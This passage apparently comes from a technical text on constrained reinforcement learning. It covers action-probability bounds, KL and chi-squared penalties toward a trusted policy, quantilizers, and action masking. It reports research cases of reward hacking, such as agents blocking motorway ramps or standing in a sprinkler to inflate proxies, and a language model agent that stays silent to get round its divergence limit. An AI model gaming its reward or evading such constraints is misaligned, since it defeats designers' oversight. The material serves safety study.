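first action: 1 − x + 0.7x = 1 − 0.3x

second action: 0.7x

Since there is only one decision, the value v of the state must be at least the reward of each action, and the value program finds the x that minimizes v. At x = 0.5, the rewards are 0.85 and 0.35, so v = 0.85. At x = 2, they are 0.4 and 1.4, so v = 1.4. The minimum is at x = 1, where both rewards are 0.7, which is also the best reward the cap allows.

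At x = 1, every policy earns 0.7 in changed reward. This includes always taking the first action, which violates the cap, and always taking the second, which complies but earns nothing in the original task. The penalty makes the two actions equally good, and the bound determines the 70/30 mix. When the multiplier is positive, the optimal policy must reach the cap, so it takes the first action with probability exactly 0.7.

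A program that only searches for the highest-value action can't recover the mix. For methods based on values alone, De Cooman and Suykens give a formula that divides the probability equally between tied actions. Here that would be a 50/50 split, with an expected reward of 0.5. They accept that such methods are generally unsuitable for constrained problems, and recommend learning an explicit random policy if the optimum may be random.

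A lower bound gives the same result. Suppose the second action must have a probability of at least 0.3, and let x now be the multiplier r_L of that bound. The second action gains x and both actions lose 0.3x, so the changed rewards are again 1 − 0.3x and 0.7x. With two actions, an upper bound of 0.7 on one is equivalent to a lower bound of 0.3 on the other. In the two-state chain, equivalent upper and lower limits on visits gave rewards that differed by a constant at every step, but with action density bounds, the correction sums remove this difference.

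A floor of 0.7 on the first action has no effect, because the agent would take that action every time without it. The changed rewards are 1 + 0.3x for the first action and −0.7x for the second, and v is smallest at x = 0.

### What the refund is for

Suppose that before this decision the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and stop. It should decline, since the decision is worth 0.7 even with the cap. Without the refund, both actions at x = 1 would be worth 0, so the agent would take the 0.5 and end up 0.2 worse off, even though the designer never objected to it being in that state. The agent can satisfy a limit on p(s,a) by avoiding s, so it makes sense for the penalty for that kind of limit to lower the value of s. But avoiding s does not help the agent satisfy a limit on π(a|s), and the refund removes the incentive to avoid it.

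With more actions, several bounds can be tight at once. In the next example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The first has an upper bound of 0.7 on its probability, and the third has a lower bound of 0.1. We can find the best probabilities without multipliers. We first give each action its lower bound, then assign the remaining probability in decreasing order of reward, giving each action as much as its upper bound allows.

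| Pay | Limit | Best probability | Multiplier | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.7 | 0.7 | r_U = 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.22 = 0.82 |
| 0.6 | none | 0.2 | none | 0.6 + 0.22 = 0.82 |
| 0 | at least 0.1 | 0.1 | r_L = 0.6 | 0 + 0.6 + 0.22 = 0.82 |

The 0.22 combines the two correction sums, 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.1. Only the second action's probability could still move in either direction, and the multipliers, 0.4 and 0.6, are the gaps between its reward and the rewards of the other two actions. All three changed rewards equal 0.82, which is also the expected reward of the best mix (0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6).

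Greenewald and colleagues reach the same kind of solution for the health app without using multipliers. The best policy sends the best prompt with the highest permitted probability if that prompt is better than doing nothing, and with the lowest permitted probability if doing nothing is better. The rest of the time, it does nothing. Again, the limits set the probabilities, and the rewards only determine which action gets which.

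### What De Cooman and Suykens prove

The proofs use complementary slackness, the property of linear programs that a constraint with slack at the optimum has a multiplier of zero. Each density p(s,a) is the multiplier of the constraint v(s) ≥ q(s,a) in the value program, so at the optimum v(s) = q(s,a) wherever the density is positive.

The density program gives the policy with the highest average reward among those that satisfy the bounds. Any densities that satisfy the program's constraints belong to a policy that satisfies the bounds, and the program maximises that policy's average reward.

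This policy is greedy with respect to the adjusted values, which are computed from the changed reward, so every action it takes has the highest adjusted q(s,a) in its state. This follows because the value program requires v(s) to be at least q(s,a) for every action, and complementary slackness makes the two equal for each action the policy takes.

The converse is false, since always taking the first action in the 70% example is greedy at x = 1 but violates the cap. De Cooman and Suykens overlook this when they summarise their results, writing that policies that violate the constraints can no longer be greedy and that policies greedy for the optimal adjusted values solve the constrained problem. Their theorem shows only that the optimal policy is one of the greedy ones.

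*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar one-way result for limits on expected totals. At the ideal multipliers, the constrained optimum is among the policies that maximise the penalised return. The highest penalised return of any policy is at least the constrained optimum's penalised return, which is at least the optimum's ordinary return because a policy within its limits has no net penalty. By duality, the highest penalised return equals the optimum's ordinary return, so all three are equal. This argument does not rule out other maximisers that break the limits.

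As with visitation density bounds, only tight bounds change the reward, because the multipliers of the others are zero. A designer can therefore add loose bounds as a precaution without changing the solution, although they may still affect training.

As with other infeasible constraints, the multipliers grow without limit if no policy can satisfy the bounds. If both actions in the first example are capped at 0.4, for instance, their probabilities can add up to at most 0.8 instead of 1. When both caps have the multiplier x, each action loses x and gets back 0.8x, so the changed rewards are 1 − 0.2x and −0.2x. The value program minimizes v, and it can always lower v further by increasing x. Floors of 0.6 on both actions give the same changed rewards, because each action gains x and loses 1.2x.

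These results assume that a run can start in any state, which gives every state a positive density. The cliff grid doesn't meet this assumption because every run starts in the same cell. In a state that the policy never visits, d(s) and p(s,a) are both zero, so the constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 and the ratio p(s,a)/d(s) is undefined. The constraint then doesn't limit what the agent would do if something unexpected later pushed it into that state. De Cooman and Suykens say that when the assumption fails, sufficient exploration is needed so that every state can be visited.

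### Bounds without multipliers

For a finite set of actions, we can avoid both the assumption and the multipliers. An action density bound applies to each state separately, so we can treat every permitted mix of actions as a single action and write an ordinary Bellman equation:

v(s) = the largest value of Σ π(a|s)q(s,a) over all π(·|s) within the bounds

Here q(s,a) uses the original reward and assumes that the agent also keeps to its bounds in later states. The filling rule from the three-action example, with q(s,a) in place of the pay, finds the best mix in each state. On the cliff grid with the 5% floor, this method would lead the agent away from the edge, because the values of the edge cells include the risk of falling. The method also gives a permitted policy in states the agent never visits.

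In visited states, the adjusted values from the value program equal these, so the refund makes an adjusted value equal to the return the constrained agent can expect. Budget constraints don't have this property. With the budget in the two-state chain, the adjusted value of R was −10/9, although the agent earns 1 at every step there.

De Cooman and Suykens don't compare their learned penalties with this more direct approach. One advantage of their method is that it treats action density bounds the same way as budgets, visitation density bounds and transition constraints, so a designer can combine them all in one program. But if action density bounds are the only constraints and there are few actions, it is not clear that learning a penalty for each state and action is worth the trouble.

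### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, the limits apply to a probability density, which can exceed 1. For example, a policy that chooses a torque uniformly from an interval of width 0.1 has a density of 10 on that interval. The sums in the conditions on π_L and π_U become integrals over the range of actions, as do the correction sums in the changed reward.

Suppose a motor accepts torques from −2 to 2, a range of width 4. A constant upper bound on the policy's probability density must be at least 0.25, because the total probability must equal 1 and can be at most 4 times the bound. If the bound is exactly 0.25, the policy must choose the torque uniformly at random in every state. For the same reason, a constant lower bound can be at most 0.25.

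A ceiling limits how precisely the agent can act. With a ceiling of 0.5, the agent has to spread its choices over at least half the range. If a torque a earns −a² in a one-step task, the best policy is to choose uniformly between −1 and 1, for an expected reward of −1/3. The ceiling's multiplier is 1 − a² between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, and the refund is ⅔. The changed reward is then −a² − (1 − a²) + ⅔ = −1/3 for every torque from −1 to 1, and lower outside that interval. As in the 70% example, the best policy's choices tie, and the ceiling determines how the agent spreads its probability over them.

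Many learned policies for continuous control use a normal distribution, which can't take this flat shape. The peak density of a normal distribution is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so a ceiling of 0.5 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.8. At that standard deviation, the expected reward is about −0.64, ignoring the small chance of a torque outside the range. About half of the loss comes from the shape of the distribution rather than the ceiling.

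Density limits also depend on the units. If the program rescales torques to run from −1 to 1, as is common, the range is half as wide and every density doubles. A ceiling of 0.3 can be met in the original units but not in the rescaled ones, where the ceiling must be at least 0.5.

Most practical requirements concern a range of actions, since a continuous policy takes any exact torque with probability zero unless it puts a lump of probability there. To keep torques above 1 to at most 10% of choices in a state, the designer can set a ceiling of 0.1 on the density between 1 and 2. But this also prevents the agent from concentrating those choices on a torque of, say, 1.2, which the designer may not mind. Similarly, a floor of 0.5 on the density between −0.5 and 0.5 ensures a gentle torque at least half the time, but forces the agent to spread that half evenly over the interval. Limiting the total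 probability of the range would be more direct, and *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* does this for groups of actions. The derivation above also works for such a limit, with one multiplier for the whole range.

De Cooman and Suykens derive their results only for finite sets of states and actions. Their one experiment with continuous actions, on a pendulum, did not use action density bounds, so it does not show how well such bounds work for continuous actions.

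## Keeping action probabilities close to a trusted policy

Action density bounds need a number for every action in every state. The agent on the cliff grid can act in 37 cells, so setting a lower and an upper limit for each of its four actions takes 296 numbers. A program that writes text would need far more, because it chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step. A designer can avoid most of this work by starting from a policy whose behaviour is already acceptable, such as an older controller or the habits of human operators. The designer can then set limits relative to this trusted policy, written π_T(a|s). For all states, a single number can limit how much more the learned policy favours an action than the trusted policy does.

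### A penalty for departing

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a state s it is

KL(s) = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/π_T(a|s)]

where the sum runs over the actions. This is the average, over the learned policy's own choices, of the logarithm of how much likelier each choice has become. It is zero if the two policies agree. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

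KL regularisation subtracts the divergence from the reward at every step, with a weight α:

maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ [r(s,a) − α KL(s)]

De Cooman and Suykens, who call the trusted policy a teacher and later test one against explicit bounds, show that this also amounts to a changed reward, r(s,a) − α log [π(a|s)/π_T(a|s)]. Since the designer sets α, KL regularisation is a fixed penalty. Its solution is

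π(a|s) = π_T(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

where q(s,a) takes later penalties into account and Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a one-step choice, the penalised reward of any policy equals α log Z minus α times that policy's divergence from the solution. A divergence is never negative, so the solution itself does best. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule: the trusted policy is the prior, and the exponential of the reward plays the part of the evidence.

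A high α keeps the learned policy near the trusted one, and as α approaches zero the trusted policy loses its influence. De Cooman and Suykens note that designers usually lower α during training so that the agent becomes independent of the trusted policy. This makes sense if the trusted policy is only there to speed up learning, but it removes the protection if the trusted policy is there for safety.

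The penalty can also be too weak from the start. Suppose the trusted policy takes an action 1% of the time, and the action yields 10 more reward than the alternative. At α = 1, the odds of taking it rise from 1:99 by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the learned policy takes it about 99.6% of the time. Taking it every time would incur a penalty of only log 100 ≈ 4.6, less than the 10 in added reward. To hold the action at 2%, α would have to be about 14, or about 142 if the action yielded 100 more reward than the alternative.

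In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a fixed penalty for diverging from a trusted policy. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything, so they switched to a limit on the divergence.

Such a limit does not depend on the scale of the reward. In the example, a limit of 0.0039 nats lets the 1% action rise to 2%. The same limit lets a 50% action rise only to about 54%, but it lets a 0.01% action rise to about 0.19%, nineteen times its original probability. Because KL divergence is an average, it lets the rarest actions grow by the largest factor, and these may be the ones the designer worries about most. Some other measures are worse. Total variation distance, which depends on differences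 between probabilities instead of their ratios, would let the agent give a few per cent to an action that the trusted policy never takes. KL divergence is infinite in that case, so any finite limit excludes the action.

### A ceiling on the ratio

A more direct way to protect rare actions is to cap the ratio:

π(a|s) ≤ k π_T(a|s)

With k = 2, no action may be more than twice as likely as it is under the trusted policy. This is an action density bound with π_U = kπ_T, so in a one-step choice the filling rule from the previous section assigns the highest-reward actions k times their trusted probability until the total reaches 1.

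The result is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper. It ranks the trusted policy's choices by reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. Here q = 1/k, so the ceiling is π_T(a|s)/q in Taylor's notation. (This q is unrelated to the value q(s,a).) *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, illustrates the problem with a program that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

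The ceiling limits harm that the designer has not described. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm an action does. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of k,

Σ π(a)h(a) ≤ k Σ π_T(a)h(a)

so the expected harm is at most k = 1/q times the trusted policy's. Nobody needs to know h. The ceiling is also necessary for this guarantee, because if one action exceeded it, a harm of 1 for that action and 0 for the others would break the inequality. So the quantilizer earns the most reward of any policy that keeps within k times the trusted policy's harm whatever the harm turns out to be.

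The next example has four actions.

| Pay | Trusted policy | Ceiling of 2 | KL regularisation, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 19% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 98.8% |
| Expected pay | 0.78 | 1.56 | 9.89 |

Under the ceiling, the last action would stay at 2% even if its reward were a million, because only the ranking of the rewards matters. The designer wants this if the 10 is due to a fault in the reward, but if the 10 is genuine, the ceiling gives up most of the available reward. The ceiling also drops the trusted policy's most common action, which may matter if the agent took that action for a reason the reward leaves out. KL regularisation never reduces an action's probability to zero, whereas a designer using a ceiling would have to add a lower bound to prevent this.

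The two methods are more similar than they appear in the table. If the values of the actions in a state differ by at most D, the solution under KL regularisation never makes an action more than exp(D/α) times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. Choosing α = D/log k therefore guarantees a ceiling of k. For D = 10 and k = 2, this gives α ≈ 14.4, close to the figure of 14 above. But a designer rarely knows D before training, and one large error in the reward can increase it.

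### Small departures over many steps

The harm guarantee above covers a single choice. Over a run, the ratios multiply. If an outcome needs ten particular moves in a row and the trusted policy makes each of them half the time, that policy reaches the outcome in one run in 1,024. A ceiling of 2 at every step lets the learned policy make each move every time, so the outcome can happen in every run. On the cliff grid, a trusted policy that steps down 5% of the time takes the three steps from the top row into the cliff on one attempt in 8,000. A ceiling of 2 can raise that to one in 1,000.

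Harm can also accumulate without any such sequence. If the learned policy takes a fatal action with a probability of 1% at each step, it has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of doing so within 100 steps. A ceiling of 2 allows this if the trusted policy takes the action with a probability of 0.5% at each step. The trusted policy would then have a 39% chance of taking the fatal action within 100 steps, so the main problem is that the designer trusted a policy that looks safe at each step but isn't safe over a run.

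A ceiling on the probability of whole runs would restore the guarantee. If no complete run is more than k times as likely as under the trusted policy, the expected harm over the run is at most k times the trusted policy's. If every step has the same ceiling, that ceiling must be the T-th root of k for a run of T steps. With k = 2 and T = 100, no action could be more than 0.7% more likely than under the trusted policy, which leaves the agent little room to improve. The agent would do better to depart from the trusted policy only at the few steps where this increases its reward most.

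The KL divergence between two policies over a run is the expected sum of their divergences at each step. A divergence of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps. With 10 nats, the learned policy can do in every run something that the trusted policy does in one run in 22,000, since ln 22,000 ≈ 10. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who train language models to track the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per token (a word or word fragment).

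### Comparing visits instead of actions

Another way to deal with accumulation is a visitation density bound, which requires p(s,a) ≤ k p_T(s,a), where p and p_T are the visitation densities of the learned and trusted policies, measuring how often each policy visits a state-action pair. Multiplying both sides by the harm of each pair and summing gives the same guarantee as before, but for the discounted total over a whole run.

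Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use an average of this ratio. Their measure is the χ² divergence between visitation densities:

χ² = Σ p(s,a) [p(s,a)/p_T(s,a) − 1]

A ceiling of k on the ratio implies χ² ≤ k − 1. A pair that the agent visits 100 times as often as the trusted policy contributes 99 to the average that defines χ², but only log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the corresponding KL divergence, so χ² penalizes rare pairs much more heavily.

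They start from the problem that the reward the agent trains on, the proxy, is only a stand-in for the reward the designer really cares about. They assume that the two are correlated over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Let ρ be that correlation, and let G_proxy and G_true be the learned policy's gains in average reward over the trusted policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. Their theorem is

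G_true ≥ (1/ρ) [G_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

provided that the learned policy visits only pairs that the trusted policy also visits. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². Moving from one set of visits to another can change the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and the bound assumes that all of this change flatters the proxy.

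For example, with ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound is never positive. ρ depends on the true reward, which the designer cannot measure directly, so in practice the designer has to guess the weight of the penalty.

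Laidlaw and colleagues give an example of how limits on actions can fail. A program gives insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each decision stays close to it in action probabilities, but the small reductions add up, and the patients' glucose settles far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee like theirs.

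To penalise visits, they must estimate the ratio p/p_T, which has no simple formula. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the learned policy's experience from the trusted policy's, and use its output as an estimate of the ratio's logarithm. They then subtract a penalty proportional to the estimated ratio from the agent's reward. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

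They tested this in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a penalty blocked the motorway ramps to raise it. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In a small grid with tomatoes to water, the proxy also rewarded the agent for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered to it. The other two settings were the insulin task and a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

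| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the insulin task, penalising visits closed most of the gap between the trusted policy and an agent trained on the true reward, while penalising actions gave no improvement. In the traffic task, the choice made little difference. Using χ² on actions gave about the same results as KL on actions, so the improvement came from penalising visits. The exception was the tomato grid, where the agent needed both χ² and a penalty on visits. The 8.54 in the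 tomato row also shows that training on the true reward did not always find the best policy.

These figures make every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weight by its true reward, which a designer could not do. However, they report that penalties on visits, and χ² penalties, worked over a wider range of weights. The results also depend on which visits the penalty compares. With a χ² penalty on visits to states alone, the traffic result was −2.18, barely better than the trusted policy, but the pandemic result improved to −10.68.

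For the language model, a whole response counted as one action, so visits and actions were the same. Training with the χ² penalty reached 16.94 and with the KL penalty 16.81, a difference within the variation between runs. The trusted policy reached 16.37, and training without a penalty reached 9.16. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between visits and actions to matter for language models too once training involves several turns of conversation or tools.

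### A trusted policy known only from examples

So far we have assumed that the designer can look up the trusted policy's probabilities. If the trusted policy is a group of people, the designer has only a record of what they did, and must use a model trained to imitate them instead. This is common with language models, where the reference is a network trained to predict human text.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is very good, since the people's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. But a learned policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

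Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the record so far, there is another that fits equally well, in which the people behave the same way until some new kind of event occurs and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second hypothesis needs only a slightly longer program than the first. Since the event has never occurred, no data can distinguish the two, and the imitator has to give the second some weight.

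An agent trained against this imitator can wait for the event and then switch. If the extra program takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch roughly a millionth of the weight, and the agent uses up about 14 nats by switching, but only once, however long it then maximises reward. More data hardly helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

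No real network is an imitator of this kind, so the paper also includes an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. After each reply from the student, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. An episode lasted 256 tokens. The network's design limited the agent's total departure from Mixtral's own predictions to 10 or 20 nats per episode.

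With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as a neutral reply and earned 0.5. The agent used much of its 20 nats in the first few turns, after which silence was the predictable continuation and added almost no divergence. With a 10-nat limit, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the unmodified model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Empty replies were no less frequent in longer episodes, where the divergence per token was smaller, and under the 20-nat limit they were more frequent.

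The experiment shows clearly that an agent can use a one-off departure to change the rest of a run. It is weaker evidence that the imitator caused this, because a limit of 10 nats allows any behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 even when the reference is perfect. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that so many real conversations contain a persistently silent teacher, but this is a guess, since they could not measure the agent's divergence from the people who wrote the text. In their theory, the agent's behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, but they acknowledge that silence was simple for some other reason. The results come from three runs with the 20-nat limit and three with the 10-nat limit, after they discarded a fourth in which the agent had learned too little.

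The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 70% and 30%, the cautious imitator uses 70% and 10%. It asks a person for help with the remaining 20% probability. As long as the true description of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people. The same is true of a ratio ceiling.

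The requests for help become rare over time. However, nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. Training several networks and taking the lowest of their probabilities might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the networks might all miss the same possibility.

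### References that nobody has to trust

A reference can be useful even if it is not a good policy. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) want separate training runs of the same program to produce agents that behave alike, so that a designer who changes the reward can tell whether a difference in behaviour is due to the change or to chance. They regularise every run towards the uniform policy, which picks each action with equal probability.

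Their theorem shows that if two runs' value estimates in a state differ by at most Δ, and α is at least Δ/κ, then the KL divergence between the runs' policies is at most 2κ. With Δ = 3 and α = 6, κ is 0.5 and the divergence is at most 1 nat. The proof also shows that neither policy makes any action more than e^(2κ) times as likely as the other does. Since a run has no access to other runs, their method, QED, trains two value estimates within one run and uses the difference between them in place of the difference between runs. QED raises α in states where the two estimates disagree and lowers it as they converge.

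On 18 simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, QED reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold with little loss of reward. At the strictest settings, the better of two base algorithms lost about 5% of its reward and the other lost more than 10%. A high fixed α also made the runs similar, but at the lowest divergence it gave about 7% less reward than QED. For a designer who uses KL regularisation with a real trusted policy, setting α state by state may be the most useful part. Consistent runs can still be unsafe, since they can all learn the same bad behaviour.

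Regularisation towards a reference policy can also be combined with a budget constraint. If λ is the learned penalty on a cost and q_c(s,a) is the expected future cost of an action, the best policy is proportional to π_T(a|s) exp([q(s,a) − λq_c(s,a)]/α), so every costly action loses some probability. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) changes the cost term so that it affects only actions whose estimated cost is above a threshold, which falls as λ grows. The relative probabilities of the other actions stay the same. The reference in this paper is random noise that keeps the agent exploring. In tests on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the average final cost was within the budget on every task.

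The simplest reference is a single set of action probabilities for all states. In *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, Maree and Omlin (2022) trained an agent to cross a six-by-six grid, with reference probabilities of 0% for turning left, 60% for going straight and 40% for turning right. The penalty was twice the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the reference. When the destination lay to the left, the agent reached it by a series of right turns. When it lay straight ahead, the agent did not turn at all, so the reference worked as a preference rather than a quota. A second agent, with the left and right probabilities swapped, learned to turn only left.

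The evidence is mainly a handful of example routes, and the penalty is weaker than they suggest because it has a maximum of about 1.01 per step. An agent that always turned left would incur that maximum, compared with 0.21 for always going straight, and a valuable enough left turn would outweigh the difference. KL regularisation towards the same pattern would rule out left turns entirely, because the pattern gives them a probability of zero.

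## Ruling out actions completely

A learned penalty or a KL term can make a bad action rare, but the policy usually still gives it some probability, and early in training that probability can be large. For some actions, the designer needs the probability to be exactly zero, both during and after training. This is an action density bound with an upper limit of zero. If a program can work out which actions are safe in the current state, it can enforce this limit directly, without a multiplier.

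### Masking a list of actions

When the actions form a finite list, the usual method is masking. A policy network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Before the softmax, a mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −10⁸. The forbidden actions then have practically zero probability, and the other probabilities all grow by the same factor.

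Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions whose scores are all 1, so each has a probability of 25%. Masking the third action raises the others to 33% and also changes the training update. If the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, training without the mask changes the four scores in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the mask, the proportions are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the masked action's score does not change. Huang and Ontañón prove that the update with the mask is the correct gradient for the masked policy.

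They then trained agents to gather resources in μRTS, a small strategy game, on square maps 4 to 24 cells wide. A random choice of which unit to command was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35% on the largest. With a mask on the choice of unit and target, the agents reached a return of 40 on every map, after 9% to 18% of the training steps. Agents with a fixed penalty for invalid actions matched this only on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01. On the larger maps, their average return was never above 1. These figures are averages over four runs.

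A mask prevents invalid actions only while it is in place. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the agent on the largest map chose an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps, and its return fell to 17. The agent had not learned to avoid masked actions because the update never changes their scores.

Methods that learn q(s,a) need the mask in their updates too. Suppose we forbid "down" in the ten edge cells of the cliff grid and start every estimate at zero. The agent never tries "down" there, so that estimate stays at zero, while the true values of these cells lie between −11 and −2. An update based on the highest estimate in the next cell would use the forbidden action's zero and overrate every route along the edge. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) therefore take the maximum over safe actions only.

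### Correcting what the agent proposes

Continuous actions have no list of scores to mask, so a program can instead check each action the agent proposes and correct it if it is unsafe. Replacement substitutes a random safe action or a fixed fallback, such as braking. Projection substitutes the nearest safe action, which usually requires solving an optimisation problem. Resampling draws new actions from the policy until one is safe.

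The designer then has to decide which action the agent should learn from. Suppose the agent proposes a torque of 1.5 and the program applies 1 instead. If the agent records the result under 1.5, it treats the correction as part of the environment. Recording the result under 1 is accurate, but that action didn't come directly from the agent's policy, so this option suits algorithms that learn from stored experience better than those that need samples from the current policy.

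Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Agents under all three methods never broke the safety limits during training, whereas unconstrained agents did. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and needed fewer corrections than projection. Penalising each correction also improved training.

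The comparison is less fair to masking. Krasowski and colleagues had to devise a version for continuous actions, which shrinks the agent's range of actions to a box with the same centre as that range. If the safe actions lie mostly to one side, the box leaves out many of them.

### A normal distribution limited to the range −1 to 1

Suppose a policy draws a torque from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but only torques from −1 to 1 are safe. The distribution puts 68.3% of its probability inside this range and 15.9% beyond each edge.

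Projection moves every action beyond an edge of the range onto that edge, so the agent applies a torque of exactly 1 about 16% of the time, and exactly −1 equally often. Truncation cuts off the tails and multiplies the density inside the range by 1/0.683, or about 1.46, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Resampling gives the same distribution as truncation, because the accepted draws keep their relative frequencies. Random replacement takes the 31.7% of the probability that lies outside the range and spreads it evenly over the range.

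| Method | Density at 0 | Density just inside an edge | Probability of each exact edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.40 | 0.24 | 16% |
| Random replacement | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Truncation or resampling | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0 |

These differences matter because common training algorithms use the logarithm of the policy's density. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses it to compare the new policy with the old one. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses it to calculate entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices, and adds an entropy bonus to the reward.

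Truncation raises the log density of every safe torque by ln 1.46, or about 0.38. This shift would be harmless if it were constant, but it changes with the policy. If training moves the mean to 1, only 47.7% of the untruncated distribution lies inside the range, and the shift grows to 0.74.

The entropy falls from 1.42 nats to 0.68, just below the maximum of 0.69, which a uniform choice over the range would give. A program that still uses the formula for the full normal distribution could increase its entropy bonus without limit by widening the distribution, although the real entropy can hardly rise further. Projection puts nonzero probability on each of the two edges, so the entropy formula for densities no longer applies.

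When the mean is 1, the gradient of the full normal distribution's log density with respect to the mean is a − 1, which is negative for every torque a inside the range. For the truncated distribution, the gradient is a − 0.28, where 0.28 is the truncated policy's average torque. If a torque of 0.5 turns out well, the correct update raises the mean, but an update based on the full distribution lowers it.

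Such errors cancel on average if training weights each action by exactly how much better it was than the policy's average. In practice, algorithms only estimate this difference, and PPO also reuses each batch of experience for several updates while the shift changes. Huang and Ontañón saw a similar problem with discrete actions when they sampled from the masked policy but updated it with unmasked probabilities. The policy changed much more between updates, and on the largest map the agent needed 49% of the training steps instead of 18%.

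The errors can also push the policy away from the safe range. With the mean at 5, the truncated policy applies torques close to 1, and its true entropy is about −0.5 (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative). If the program estimates the entropy from the full distribution's log densities at these torques, it gets 9.9. Adding this estimate to the reward encourages the policy to move its mean even further out.

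Projection makes the gradient noisy instead. With the mean back at 0, draws of 1.1 and 2.5 both result in a torque of 1, but the usual gradient is 1.1 for the first and 2.5 for the second. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) uses the gradient of the log-probability of drawing any value above 1, which is about 1.53 for both draws. This is also the average of the usual gradient over all draws above 1, so the estimate stays correct on average but varies less. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the method to a wider class of distributions and proves a stronger guarantee of reduced variance.

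### Testing truncation

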